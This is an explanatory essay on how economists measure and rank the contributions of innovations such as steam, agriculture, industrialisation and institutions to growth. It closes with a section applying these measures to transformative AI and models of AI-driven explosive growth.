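Steam is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that spreads across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. Such a technology usually starts crude and improves over decades, so a small early effect may grow. Electricity gave American growth its largest boost about 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings to make full use of it.

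The same features make a general-purpose technology's contribution to growth hard to measure. Many of its benefits appear as higher productivity in other industries, where they mix with the effects of better management, new institutions and unrelated inventions. Rosenberg and Trajtenberg, in *A General Purpose Technology at Work*, call steam's contribution to growth "far from transparent". They study how the Corliss engine, an efficient American design, contributed to the growth of US industry and cities in the late nineteenth century. Factories that used water power had to be near suitable rivers, but steam engines allowed them to operate in cities, close to workers and suppliers. If a factory became more productive after moving to a city, part of the gain came from the engine and part from the city, and the accounts don't separate the two.

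Crafts thinks steam brought few such gains before 1850. Canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow, and inventors had designed the main textile machines for other sources of power. He thinks the gains were probably larger later. If so, they would strengthen his finding that steam mattered most after 1850 and raise its total contribution by an unknown amount.

By the same method, computers, software and telecommunications added 0.68 points a year to US productivity growth between 1974 and 1990, nearly twice as much as steam added in its best period. Slightly under 0.2 points of this comes from how American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, but the contribution would exceed steam's even without that adjustment. Crafts cautions that it was too early to say which technology would contribute more in total, since steam's effect lasted for decades.

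### When separate contributions do not add up

Mokyr (2008), in *The Contribution of Economic History to the study of Innovation*, argues that new technology improves an economy only if institutions, governance and ideology change with it. He adds that people often combine inventions into something that does far more than the inventions would separately. When innovations depend on one another, as the island's nets, terraces and engines do, their separate contributions add up to more than the total growth.

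Suppose a canal waters 10 fields in a valley and a new seed yields 6 sacks of grain on each field, so the harvest is 10 × 6 = 60 sacks. Nothing would grow if either the canal or the seed were missing, so each has a counterfactual contribution of 60 sacks. These contributions add up to 120 sacks, twice the actual harvest.

Innovations that can replace one another get too little credit when each is measured by the loss from removing it alone. By Fogel's figures, removing railways from long-distance farm trade would have cost $70 million, while removing boats as well would have cost about $4 billion. If railways could have replaced boats at little extra cost, each would appear nearly worthless by this measure, even though the country badly needed at least one of them.

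The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out the gains from cooperation, makes the contributions add up. It imagines the innovations arriving one at a time, records how much output rises when each arrives, and averages the results over every possible order. For $n$ innovations, the share of innovation $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{all orders}}\bigl(\text{output just after } i \text{ arrives} - \text{output just before}\bigr).$$

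| Order of arrival | Canal adds | Seed adds |
|---|---|---|
| Canal, then seed | 0 | 60 |
| Seed, then canal | 60 | 0 |
| Average | 30 | 30 |

The two shares now add up to the harvest. For Fogel's long-distance trade, the Shapley value credits railways with about $2 billion, or a sixth of American output, again assuming that railways could have carried the trade without boats. That is nearly thirty times his social saving, even though both calculations use the same costs. The Shapley value is larger because it counts what railways would have added to a country that had only wagons, as well as what they added to one that already had boats. Social saving measures only the latter.

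The method requires an output figure for every combination of innovations. Two innovations have four combinations and ten have 1,024, nearly all of which never existed. The method also gives the same weight to every order in which the innovations are added, including orders that could not have happened.

De Long's unadjusted estimates show how much the choice of orders matters. With the output of foragers in 10,000 BC set at 1, farming raises output to 470 by 1800, and industry raises it to about 27,700 by 2000. We assume that nothing is possible without human intelligence and that industry adds nothing without farming.

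| Innovation | Share, averaged over all orders | Share, using only the actual order |
|---|---|---|
| Human intelligence | 33.6% | less than 0.01% |
| Agriculture | 33.6% | 1.7% |
| Industrialisation | 32.8% | 98.3% |

Both columns use the same output figures. The three innovations nearly tie in the first column because almost all the output came after 1800 and is assumed to have required all three. Industrialisation gets the most credit in the second column because it came last.

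The result also depends on how we divide the innovations. If we count the valley's canal as two inventions, a dam and a ditch, both essential, then the dam, the ditch and the seed get 20 sacks each. The canal's share rises from 30 sacks to 40, although nothing in the valley has changed. For the same reason, someone who lists agriculture as one innovation but splits industry into steam, factories and science would give industry more credit.

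### Why farming had several inventors

People in Southwest Asia, East Asia and the Americas began farming separately, so if the first farmers of Southwest Asia had failed, others would still have domesticated rice, millet or maize. By Baker's dates, the first crops would have come two or three thousand years later.

So the world did not depend on any single invention of farming. The evidence is strongest for the Americas, where an ocean separated the inventors from farmers elsewhere. But losing one group of inventors would still have mattered in some regions. Europe's first farmers came from Southwest Asia, and without them Europeans might have waited thousands of years for crops from elsewhere.

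If one group of early farmers had never existed, another group would have farmed instead, which lowers the importance of the inventors. It does not lower the importance of farming, because without farming people would have foraged, and foraging could not have fed hundreds of millions of people. Shared causes such as the warmer climate deserve more of the credit for farming's origin, but they fed nobody until people planted crops.

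Industrialisation offers no similar test, because it began in Britain and reached other countries before they could industrialise independently. Christiano thinks China would probably have done so within a few centuries, and Garfinkel doubts it, but both views are judgements about what would have happened if industrialisation had not spread from Britain. Some of the discoveries behind industry were made independently by more than one person, as when Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus.

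### Ranking inventions by the wording of patents

Another approach is to rank individual inventions. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020) did this for over nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010, using only the patents' text. They counted a patent as important if it differed from earlier patents but resembled later ones.

1. Give each word or phrase in a patent more weight if the patent uses it often and earlier patents rarely did.
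2. Compare the weighted wording of two patents and score their similarity from 0 to 1.
3. Add up the patent's similarity to those filed in the years after it, and divide by its similarity to those filed in the five years before it.

Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for an electric motor scores well because it was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", which later became common. A 1990 General Motors patent for an ignition system also used the phrase, but thousands of earlier patents had already done so.

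Researchers more often count how many later patents cite an invention. But American patents have recorded citations consistently only since 1947, and the counts can be a poor guide to importance. By 2018, Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent had 10 citations, one fewer than a patent granted in 2002 to a five-year-old for a way of swinging on a swing.

Kelly and colleagues call the top tenth of patents breakthroughs and find three waves of them, led by electricity and transport in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications after 1980. The dating depends on the details of the method. *Which Revolution Is More Historic* (Andrews, 2017) describes an earlier version of the ranking in which the biggest surge came in the early to mid-1800s, with vulcanised rubber, the elevator and the sewing machine.

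As a check, Kelly and colleagues looked up about 250 famous patents, which on average ranked above 74% of all patents. Pasteurisation and Morse code, however, ranked in the bottom fifth. The earlier version put the safety pin and condensed milk in the top 1%, alongside the electric light and the aeroplane.

The method can miss inventions that were slow to catch on, and it can favour fields where people file many similar patents, as software companies have done recently. It leaves out anything without a US patent, including farming, writing and the limited company. The data also begin 71 years after Watt's patent, too late to cover the start of the Industrial Revolution.

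A high score shows that later inventors wrote about similar things, but they may not have needed the earlier patent, and it may not have raised output. In a 2018 version, Kelly and colleagues report that their counts of breakthroughs strongly predict productivity, but inventors may be busiest when other causes are already making the economy more productive. The peaks also don't show when an invention contributed most to growth. Patents for electrical inventions surged in the 1880s, but electricity contributed most to American growth in the early twentieth century.

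## Institutions and other intangible capital

Lists of inventions usually leave out courts, property rights and companies, although people could hardly trade or invest on a large scale without them. These are institutions, the formal and informal rules under which people produce and trade. Many economists count institutions as part of intangible capital, meaning lasting productive assets without physical form, such as skills, knowledge and organisation. By some estimates, intangible capital makes up most of the world's wealth, so how we treat it could change how agriculture and industrialisation rank.

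### Innovations, conditions or results

Some institutions resemble inventions. A patent law, for example, has authors and a date, and other countries can copy it. Reamer lists institutions as one of the five types of invention. But nobody designed the trust that lets strangers do business. It may have grown over centuries, and it is more like a favourable background condition, such as a mild climate, than an invention. Other institutions may result from growth, since a rich country can afford well-paid judges and its merchants have more property to protect.

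Science is just as hard to classify. The experimental method was itself an innovation, many later inventions depended on it, and it relied a good deal on the work of earlier craftsmen who made lenses, clocks and printing presses.

The choice affects the ranking because human intelligence, agriculture and industrialisation had almost equal Shapley shares of modern output. The next table recalculates the shares on the assumption that industrial growth needed modern institutions as much as it needed machines.

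| Modern institutions count as | Their share of the credit | Industrial technology's share | Output lost without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| An innovation | 24.6% | 24.6% | 98.3% |
| A condition | none | 32.8% | 98.3% |
| A result of growth | none | 32.8% | none |

If institutions count as an innovation, human intelligence and agriculture each get a 25.4% share, slightly more than industrial technology. But if modern law and modern machines are two halves of industrialisation, their combined share is 49.2%, which puts industrialisation far ahead. If institutions count as a condition instead, they drop off the list, even though nearly all modern output would disappear without them.

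English courts enforced property rights for centuries before growth sped up, so those rights are better described as a condition for faster growth than as the new element. This argument from timing is weaker for institutions that changed during industrialisation, such as company law.

### The World Bank's estimate of intangible capital

The best-known attempt to value intangible capital is the World Bank's *Where Is the Wealth of Nations?* (2006), which covers 120 countries in the year 2000. The method works backwards from consumption:

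1. Project the country's consumption over the next 25 years, after reducing it to a sustainable level if the country is running down its assets.
2. Discount each year's consumption by 4% a year and add up the results to get total wealth.
3. Subtract produced capital, which includes machinery, buildings and urban land.
4. Subtract natural capital, which includes farmland, forests and minerals.

The remainder is intangible capital. In symbols,

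$$\text{intangible capital} = \sum_{t=1}^{25}\frac{C_t}{(1.04)^t} - K - N,$$

where $C_t$ is consumption in year $t$, $K$ is produced capital and $N$ is natural capital. The reasoning is that wealth is worth whatever it will allow people to consume. If a country consumes more than its machines and land seem able to support, it must have other assets.

| Countries (oil states excluded) | Wealth per person | Natural | Produced | Intangible |
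|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | $7,532 | 26% | 16% | 59% |
| Middle-income | $27,616 | 13% | 19% | 68% |
| High-income | $439,063 | 2% | 17% | 80% |
| World | $95,860 | 4% | 18% | 78% |

The World Bank concludes that rich countries are rich mainly because of their people's skills and the quality of their institutions. To separate the two, its researchers compared 79 countries. They assumed that intangible capital $R$ depends on average years of schooling $S$, money sent home by workers abroad $F$, and an index of the rule of law $L$:

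$$R = A\,S^{0.53}\,F^{0.12}\,L^{0.83}$$

The estimated exponents mean, for example, that a country with a 1% higher score for the rule of law tends to have 0.83% more intangible capital. From these results, the World Bank attributes 57% of intangible capital worldwide to the rule of law, 36% to schooling and 7% to money from abroad.

### Is the rule of law worth 45% of world wealth?

If intangible capital is 78% of world wealth and the rule of law is 57% of intangible capital, simply multiplying the percentages would make the rule of law worth about 45% of world wealth. That would be nearly $43,000 per person, more than twice the value of all the world's machines and buildings. The Council of American Ambassadors' *Quantifying the Wealth of Nations* interprets the figures in much the same way, and calls it fair to attribute roughly half of intangible wealth to social capital, meaning institutions,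 trust and shared attitudes.

The multiplication is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Intangible capital is a residual, so it includes every omission and mistake in the other figures. For instance, the World Bank had no data on diamonds, so it counted Botswana's diamond wealth as intangible. Counting the diamonds as natural capital would move $7,400 per person out of intangible capital, cutting it by roughly a quarter to about $21,000.

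The residual can be negative, as in Nigeria (−71% of total wealth) and the Republic of Congo (−346%). The World Bank sensibly attributes this to the extremely low returns these oil producers earn on their assets, which keep their consumption small compared with the measured value of what they own. Schools and courts can't be worth minus three times a country's wealth, so the residual isn't simply their value.

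The assumptions about the future also matter. In a hypothetical country, people consume $1,000 each this year and have $6,000 each in produced and natural capital.

| Assumption | Total wealth per person | Intangible share |
|---|---|---|
| Level consumption for 25 years, discounted at 4% | $15,600 | 62% |
| The same, discounted at 2% | $19,500 | 69% |
| Consumption grows by 2.5% a year, discounted at 4% | $20,300 | 70% |
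| Level consumption for 50 years, discounted at 4% | $21,500 | 72% |

Nothing about the country's laws or schools differs between the rows. An optimistic forecast is enough to create several thousand dollars of intangible capital.

The regression's three exponents add up to 1.48, so taken literally they would explain 148% of the residual. The World Bank found that the data could not rule out a sum of exactly 1, so it assumed that sum. Dividing each exponent by 1.48 gives 56%, 36% and 8%, almost the same as the published shares. The shares therefore describe how strongly each factor varies with intangible capital across countries, and are not based on direct estimates of the value of courts or schools. The exponent for the rule of law is very uncertain, with a 95% range from about 0.1 to 1.55.

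The model is said to explain 89% of the differences between countries, but part of that comes from separate adjustments for income group. These adjustments imply that a low-income country has only about a thirteenth as much intangible capital as a high-income country with the same schooling, rule of law and money from abroad. Much of the gap in intangible capital is therefore due to something the three factors don't capture.

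A comparison between countries also can't establish whether good courts make a country rich, wealth pays for good courts, or a third factor such as education brings about both. It can't identify the institution responsible either. The rule-of-law index has a correlation of 0.975 with an index of control of corruption and 0.945 with one of government effectiveness, so either of these would probably have fit the data about as well. In a later chapter of the same study, the researchers tried to explain national income using physical capital, schooling, land, energy and six measures of institutions. None of the six had a statistically significant effect, although openness to trade and lending to private firms did.

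Even a perfect estimate of what the rule of law is worth today would not show its share of past growth. Suppose a country's wealth rises from 100 to 200 while the value of its legal system stays at 90. The legal system makes up 45% of the final wealth but none of the increase. The increase might still have been impossible without the legal system, which is the problem of joint causation.

Reason's *Our Wealthier World* (2011) reports that world wealth rose by 34% between 1995 and 2005, and that intangible capital made up 80% of the increase. This figure comes closer to a share of growth, but it covers only ten years and is a change in the same residual, which still combines law, schooling and errors.

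### Measuring human capital directly

One way to shrink the residual is to measure human capital, its largest known part. Human capital is the value of people's skills and ability to work. In the lifetime income approach, researchers estimate what people of each age, sex and level of education will earn over the rest of their working lives, and discount those earnings to the present.

In *Human Capital, Tangible Wealth, and the Intangible Capital Residual*, Hamilton and Liu (2013) used this approach to study thirteen countries, most of them rich. Human capital made up 62% of total wealth on average, four times as much as produced capital. In selected high-income countries, an average of 25% of wealth remained unexplained. Hamilton and Liu suggest this remainder represents institutions and social capital, and liken it to total factor productivity.

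If institutions are in the remainder, their value in those countries is much closer to 25% of wealth than to 45%. But the remainder also contains errors, and some of the value of institutions is probably in the human capital figure. The economics writer Ronald Bailey, quoted by the Council of American Ambassadors, asks why a Mexican who moves to the United States becomes five times as productive as one who stays at home. If the migrant's pay rises in proportion, so does the value of the migrant's human capital, even without new skills, because the lifetime income approach counts whatever American law, machinery and organisation add to the migrant's pay as human capital.

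*Measuring the Stock of Human Capital for Comparative Analysis* finds that estimates of the total also depend on the assumed growth of income and the discount rate. At a 4% discount rate, the future earnings of a worker with 40 years left to work are worth about 36% more if pay is expected to grow by 2% a year instead of staying level.

Ferreira and Hamilton, in *Comprehensive Wealth, Intangible Capital, and Development*, defend the broader residual by arguing that it explains differences in output per worker very well when it replaces human capital in the calculation. They infer that it captures a wide range of assets. However, the close fit is partly a result of the method, because the residual is calculated from consumption, and countries that produce more per worker generally consume more.

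The World Bank has since changed its method. The 2011 edition of *The Changing Wealth of Nations* still reported intangible capital, worth $540 trillion worldwide in 2005, and a co-author credited strong institutions with attracting investment. *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2018* (Lange, 2018) included the series' first explicit measure of human capital.

The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024) calculates total wealth by adding up the assets its researchers can measure. In 2020, human capital was 60% of the total, produced capital 32%, renewable natural capital 6% and nonrenewable natural capital 2%. Institutions have no separate entry, though they can still raise the value of other assets, for instance by raising wages. The accounts now contain no figure that could be read as the value of the rule of law.

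For this reason, the shares in the old and new editions can't be compared directly. Much of the rise in produced capital from 18% to 32% of world wealth arises because the total no longer includes an unexplained remainder.

### What companies own and what they share

Economists also use "intangible capital" for assets that belong to individual companies. In *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth* (2009), Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel divided these into software and databases, research and design, and a group that includes brands, staff training and the way a company organises its work. Spending on all of them is investment because companies hope it will increase their earnings for years afterwards.

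Corrado, Hulten and Sichel estimated that official American statistics for 2003 left out as much as $800 billion of such investment. Once they included it, intangible assets accounted for about 27% of the growth in output per hour between 1995 and 2003, and the unexplained part of growth shrank. American statisticians have since begun to count research and development as investment, but they still treat most spending on training and reorganisation as a running cost.

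These assets differ from institutions because a company can decide how much to spend on an asset such as software and keep competitors from using it. No company owns the courts, and thousands of companies can rely on them at once. A figure for company intangibles therefore does not measure the value of property rights, even though the World Bank's old residual could include both.

A company's intangible capital matters for ranking innovations because it can hide a new technology's early effect. Suppose a factory with 100 workers makes 100 units a year. Its owner buys new machines and moves ten workers from production to planning a new layout and training the others.

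| Period | Goods produced | Value of new organisation created | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| During the change | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| After the change | 106 | 0 | 106 |

Statisticians record only the goods, so they see output per worker fall by 10% and then rise by 18%, although the factory's total output was steady and then rose by 6%. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity falls before it rises. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), they estimated that American total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures implied, after adjusting for hidden investment related to computer hardware and software.

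The estimate relies heavily on share prices. If investors value a company at much more than its recorded assets, Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer that it has unrecorded ones. A stock market bubble would make the hidden investment look too large.

Because of a J-curve, a ranking based on growth rates can date a technology's effect years or decades too late. But the J-curve can also easily be used to excuse a technology that never raises productivity. We would expect productivity to dip both when a useful technology requires reorganisation and when a useless one wastes people's time, so only later gains can distinguish the two.

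### Settler mortality and property rights

To find out whether institutions cause growth, we need differences in institutions that didn't arise from differences in wealth. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson looked for them in the history of European colonies. Their study, *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), starts from the fact that Europeans died of malaria and yellow fever at very different rates in different places. Annual deaths per 1,000 settlers or soldiers were about 9 in New Zealand, 15 in the United States and 2,004 in Nigeria. (A rate above 1,000 is possible because new arrivals replaced the dead within the year.)

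Europeans settled in large numbers where they could survive, and set up laws that protected their own property. Elsewhere, they were more likely to set up governments designed to extract gold, crops or labour. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson argue that these early institutions outlasted colonial rule. They also argue that European death rates in the colonies have no important effect on incomes today except through these institutions, because local adults had considerable immunity to the diseases that killed Europeans.

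"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" first used settler mortality to predict how well each of 64 former colonies protected investors' property from seizure between 1985 and 1995, on a scale from 0 to 10. It then used only the part of the score that settler mortality predicted to explain income per person in 1995. Each extra point raised the logarithm of income by 0.94, multiplying income by about 2.6.

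Chile scored 2.24 points more than Nigeria. By this estimate, the gap in institutions would make Chile about eight times as rich, while the actual ratio was between twelve and thirteen. A simple comparison of scores and incomes gives 0.52 per point, or a threefold difference. The correction raises the estimate, which is surprising because removing the influence of wealth on institutions should lower it. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson explain that the index is a crude measure of institutions, and that errors in it weaken the simple relationship.

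David Albouy challenged the mortality figures in a 2012 comment. He pointed out that 36 of the 64 countries had no figure of their own and were assigned one from another country, often on doubtful evidence. The figures also combined death rates for labourers, bishops, soldiers in barracks and soldiers on campaign, who died at a higher rate than those in barracks. When Albouy allowed for these problems, mortality no longer predicted institutions reliably, and the effect of institutions on income became too uncertain to estimate.

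Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that he had discarded nearly 60% of the sample, including all of Latin America, despite good evidence that Europeans died in large numbers in many of those places. They also found that their result held up better when they limited the influence of the most extreme death rates. Their reply is reasonable about the general pattern, since West Africa was clearly deadlier for Europeans than New Zealand, but it gives less support to the precise figure of 0.94.

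Edward Glaeser, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer raised a different objection in *Do Institutions Cause Growth?* (2004). Settlers brought education and skills as well as laws, and they built schools, so low settler mortality could have raised incomes through human capital. When Glaeser and colleagues used settler history to predict schooling as well as institutions, schooling appeared to matter more.

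They also questioned what the index measures. A dictator who chooses to leave investors alone can score as well as a government that cannot legally seize property. South Korea grew quickly under authoritarian rulers and became a democracy afterwards, which suggests that good policies and education can come before good institutions.

This objection is harder to answer than Albouy's, because more accurate mortality data would not resolve it. Settlers brought laws, schools and technical knowledge at the same time, so we can't use settler mortality alone to determine which of them raised later incomes.

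Even if all its figures are right, the study is also of limited use for ranking innovations, because it compares countries at a time when all of them could, in principle, use the same engines, vaccines and fertilisers. Institutions may largely explain why Chile made better use of these technologies than Nigeria did, but they can't explain why the technologies existed. In 1700, no country had Chile's 1995 income, however secure its property rights were.

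### Mokyr's case for useful knowledge

The economic historian Joel Mokyr starts from this last point. In *The Past and the Future of Innovation* (2017), he gives three reasons why growth was slow before the Industrial Revolution: first, the Malthusian pressure of population on land; second, most growth in richer regions came from trade, specialisation and better institutions, which were easy to undo; and third, people knew too little about nature to keep improving their techniques.

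Growth based on trade often attracted people who wanted to seize the proceeds. Jacques Coeur, a fifteenth-century French merchant, was rich enough to finance much of Charles VII's war against England. The king later had him tried on charges that historians regard as trumped up, and shared his possessions with his favourites. The southern Netherlands were more prosperous than ever in the early sixteenth century, but Spanish soldiers and heavy taxes then ruined them. The Dutch Republic to the north escaped this, but the cost of defending itself left it with an enormous debt, and its growth ended in the eighteenth century.

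All these cases support the view that institutions matter, since bad government destroyed wealth. Mokyr's more important claim is that good government would not have been enough. Suppose two towns abolish the tolls between them, and each specialises in what it does best. Output might rise by 10%, but only once. Each further improvement in trade or law leaves less waste to remove, so growth slows and eventually stops unless technology also improves.

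By this reasoning, even the eightfold difference in income that Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson attribute to institutions is a one-time gain. Income would double three times and then level off.

New knowledge has no such obvious limit. Mokyr describes the earlier world as one of "iron-making without metallurgy, farming without soil science", in which inventors relied on luck, intuition and long experience. People in the West invented water power in the first century BC and improved it only slowly for almost two thousand years. In the eighteenth century, engineers began to test water wheels with careful experiments and analyse them mathematically, and progress suddenly became much faster.

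The main difficulty for this account is that the most famous industry of the period needed little science. The new textile machines used no principles that would have puzzled Archimedes, as the historian D. S. L. Cardwell put it. Inventors such as George Stephenson and Richard Trevithick also had little or no formal training. Mokyr accepts this and says the importance of science varied greatly between industries. He concedes that anyone can make a convincing case for or against its importance by choosing the right examples.

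His account therefore explains why growth continued after 1800 more persuasively than why it began. Clever mechanics might have produced one burst of improvement in textiles, like the bursts in earlier societies. A growing understanding of chemistry, heat and electricity gave later inventors new principles to work with when the simpler improvements ran out. This agrees with Crafts's finding that steam contributed most to British growth after 1850.

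An explanation of growth based on useful knowledge also has to include institutions. Scholars needed some freedom to publish unpopular results, and inventors needed some confidence that a king would not treat them as Charles VII treated Coeur. Mokyr himself sees no technological barrier to future growth but thinks institutions may become a serious concern.

### DeLong's index of ideas

If knowledge and institutions are hard to separate, we could measure them together. DeLong does this in *Slouching Towards Utopia* (2022), with an index of the value of all the useful ideas that people have applied in the world economy. It includes ideas about controlling nature, such as how to make steel, and about organising people, such as how to run a company.

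DeLong calculates the index from income per person $y$ and population $P$:

$$H = y\,\sqrt{P}$$

If income per person doubles while population stays the same, the index doubles. If population doubles while income per person stays the same, the index rises by about 41%, because people must have found better ways to support twice as many on the same land. The index is the technology term $A$ in Kremer's model, with the exponent $\alpha$ set to one half.

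The index is a compromise between total output, which gives population its full weight, and output per person, which gives it none. We can apply all three measures to De Long's older estimates without the new-goods adjustment.

| Measure | Weight on population | Growth, 10,000 BC to 1800 | Growth, 1800 to 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person | 0 | about 2.1-fold | about 8.5-fold |
| Index of ideas | 0.5 | about 31-fold | about 22-fold |
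| Total output | 1 | about 470-fold | about 59-fold |

The farming period scores only slightly higher on the index, and the two periods would tie if the weight were 0.4 instead of 0.5. The right weight depends on how much a larger population reduces output per person when technology stays the same, and this effect must have changed as land became less important. DeLong's fourfold allowance for new goods would raise the industrial figure to about 90, well above the farming figure.

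DeLong puts the main turning point at around 1870, after the first factories. In his estimates, the index grew by about 0.45% a year in the century before then and by about 2.1% a year afterwards. He credits the change to the industrial research laboratory, the modern corporation and cheap global transport and communication. The first two are ways of organising people, so on his account institutions were among the most important innovations of the industrial age.

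The index can't confirm that explanation, because it contains no information about laboratories or corporations. It would have the same value if the growth after 1870 had come entirely from chemistry or entirely from better law. Like the World Bank's residual, it is what remains after a calculation, and it includes the effects of everything from the plough to the limited company.

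## Applying the same measure to artificial intelligence

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI risk research, defined transformative AI as AI that causes a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends only on the size of the effects, so it can include a system that lacks many human abilities.

Karnofsky's colleague Ajeya Cotra put a number on the definition in 2020. Cotra defined transformative AI as software that, if people used it wherever it was profitable, would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, at 20 to 30% a year instead of 2 to 3%.

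This threshold is lower than the speed-up from industrialisation. If growth rose from 3.1% to 31%, world output would double every 2.6 years instead of every 23, a speed-up factor of about 9. Industry's factor is about 40, even at the recent pace of growth. The numerical definition also makes it circular to argue that transformative AI will cause very fast growth, because AI counts as transformative only if it would cause such growth.

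In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone objected that people used "transformative" for very different amounts of change. They call AI narrowly transformative if it irreversibly changes one field, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. They call it transformative if it changes most of life and society, as electricity did, and radically transformative if it changes the world as much as farming or industry did. In their terms, Karnofsky's definition describes only radically transformative AI.

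People outside AI research now make this comparison too. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a letter in July 2026. It warns that AI could bring an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame".

The letter doesn't specify how to measure "larger". The table shows how fast output or income would have to grow for AI to match industrialisation within thirty years on each of three measures.

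| What AI would have to match | Growth needed for thirty years |
|---|---|
| Output per person in Britain, 1700 to 1870 (2.3-fold) | 2.8% a year |
| Output per person worldwide, 1800 to 2000 (8.5-fold) | 7.4% a year |
| Total world output, 1800 to 2000 (59-fold) | 14.6% a year |

Someone who expects growth of 3% and someone who expects 15% could therefore both sign the letter.

### How AI could restore the feedback from output to ideas

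The case for very fast growth starts from Kremer's feedback between people and ideas, which weakened when richer families began to have fewer children but which AI could restore. If machines can do a researcher's job, an economy can use extra output to add researchers by building more computers, which takes far less time than raising and educating people.

Whether growth then accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A simplified model with a single technology $A$ shows why:

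$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = c\,\frac{R}{A^{\beta}}, \qquad R = (A\,Y)^{f}\,L^{1-f}$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $R$ is research effort, $L$ is a fixed number of human researchers and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI does. AI's research effort depends on both output $Y$, which pays for the computers, and technology, which makes each computer more effective as it improves. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find, and equals $1-\phi$ in Jones's equation.

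If machines and other capital do a share $a$ of the work in the rest of the economy, output eventually rises in proportion to $A^{1/(1-a)}$. Growth then accelerates if

$$f\left(1+\frac{1}{1-a}\right) > \beta.$$

The 1 inside the brackets represents technological feedback, since better technology improves the AI researchers. The fraction represents economic feedback, since better technology raises output, which funds more AI researchers.

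| Difficulty of finding ideas ($\beta$) | Share of production done by capital ($a$) | Share of research AI must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 38% |
| 2 | 40% | 75% |
| 3 | 40% | impossible, over 100% |
| 3 | 70% | 69% |

Even fully automated research can't make growth accelerate in the third row, but it can in the fourth, because there machines also do more of the work in the rest of the economy.

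*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives such a condition for an economy with several research sectors, where progress in one sector speeds up research in others. Growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedbacks together outweigh the diminishing returns to research. In money terms, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, this means that every dollar the economy spends on running AI models must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

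In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors makes output infinite within six years. Tasks that are hard to automate don't prevent this if automation of the other tasks advances fast enough.

The simulation assumes the automation and does not predict when it will happen. Like Roodman's model, it also reaches infinite output, which is impossible. The six-year result is better evidence that automating one small but important sector could affect the whole economy than it is for any date.

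The philosopher Toby Ord argues that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than such economic models suggest. The outcome depends largely on the generation time, which is the length of one cycle of the feedback loop. Suppose each generation of AI takes six months to build the next, and that the first improves performance 2-fold, the second 4-fold, the third 8-fold and so on. Performance would grow far faster than exponentially, rising by a factor of $2^{55}$ after ten generations, but it would still be finite. It could become infinite by a fixed date only if the generation time kept shrinking towards zero.

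Earlier studies had similar findings. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively ruled out a tenfold acceleration in growth. In the model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI does 30% of economically useful tasks, but growth above 30% requires AI to do roughly 50 to 70% of those tasks. The model's builders were surprised at how quickly explosive growth appeared.

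*Explosive growth from substitution* argues that the Industrial Revolution took off because new technology let producers use less land, which had always limited output. AI could let them use less labour in the same way. The largest uncertainty is how much of the cost of supplying AI still goes on human work. If most of the money spent on a data centre goes to builders, electricians and engineers, the number of machine workers can't grow much faster than the number of people who make them.

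### Is the Industrial Revolution a precedent?

Models can show that very fast growth is possible, but not that it is likely, so people who expect it also appeal to history. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu notes that growth accelerated after farming began and again after industry began, and suggests that an acceleration of the size under debate is "something of a historical norm". He adds that poorer countries have often grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer ones. Catch-up growth is a weak precedent because those countries could copy existing technology, but it does show that people can build factories and change jobs fast enough for double-digit growth.

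Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, tests whether industrialisation supports predictions of explosive growth from AI. Between 1252 and 1652, British output per person grew by about 0.07% a year. By 1850 it was growing by about 1.02% a year, roughly 15 times as fast, and it kept up that rate until 1913. Those who expect explosive growth argue that people in the 1700s would have found this acceleration unbelievable, and that modern economists could be making the same mistake about AI.

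Clancy replies that the two cases differ. Ten times the average growth rate before industrialisation was only 0.7%, and single years with growth that high were fairly common then. Ten times today's average would be about 20%, and years with growth that high are much rarer now.

He therefore measures the industrial acceleration in standard deviations of yearly growth, which show how far growth typically varied from its average. By this measure, an equal acceleration in today's leading economies would raise growth to about 2.8% a year. Multiplying today's 2% by the factor by which growth rose during industrialisation gives 29%, while adding the same number of percentage points gives about 3%. The precedent therefore supports either a boom or an explosion in growth, depending on which method we use.

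The factor of 15 also depends on the dates chosen. Broadberry's estimates imply that growth became only 2.4 times as fast after 1700. The two figures differ partly because Clancy's earlier period ends in 1652, before English incomes rose in the late seventeenth century.

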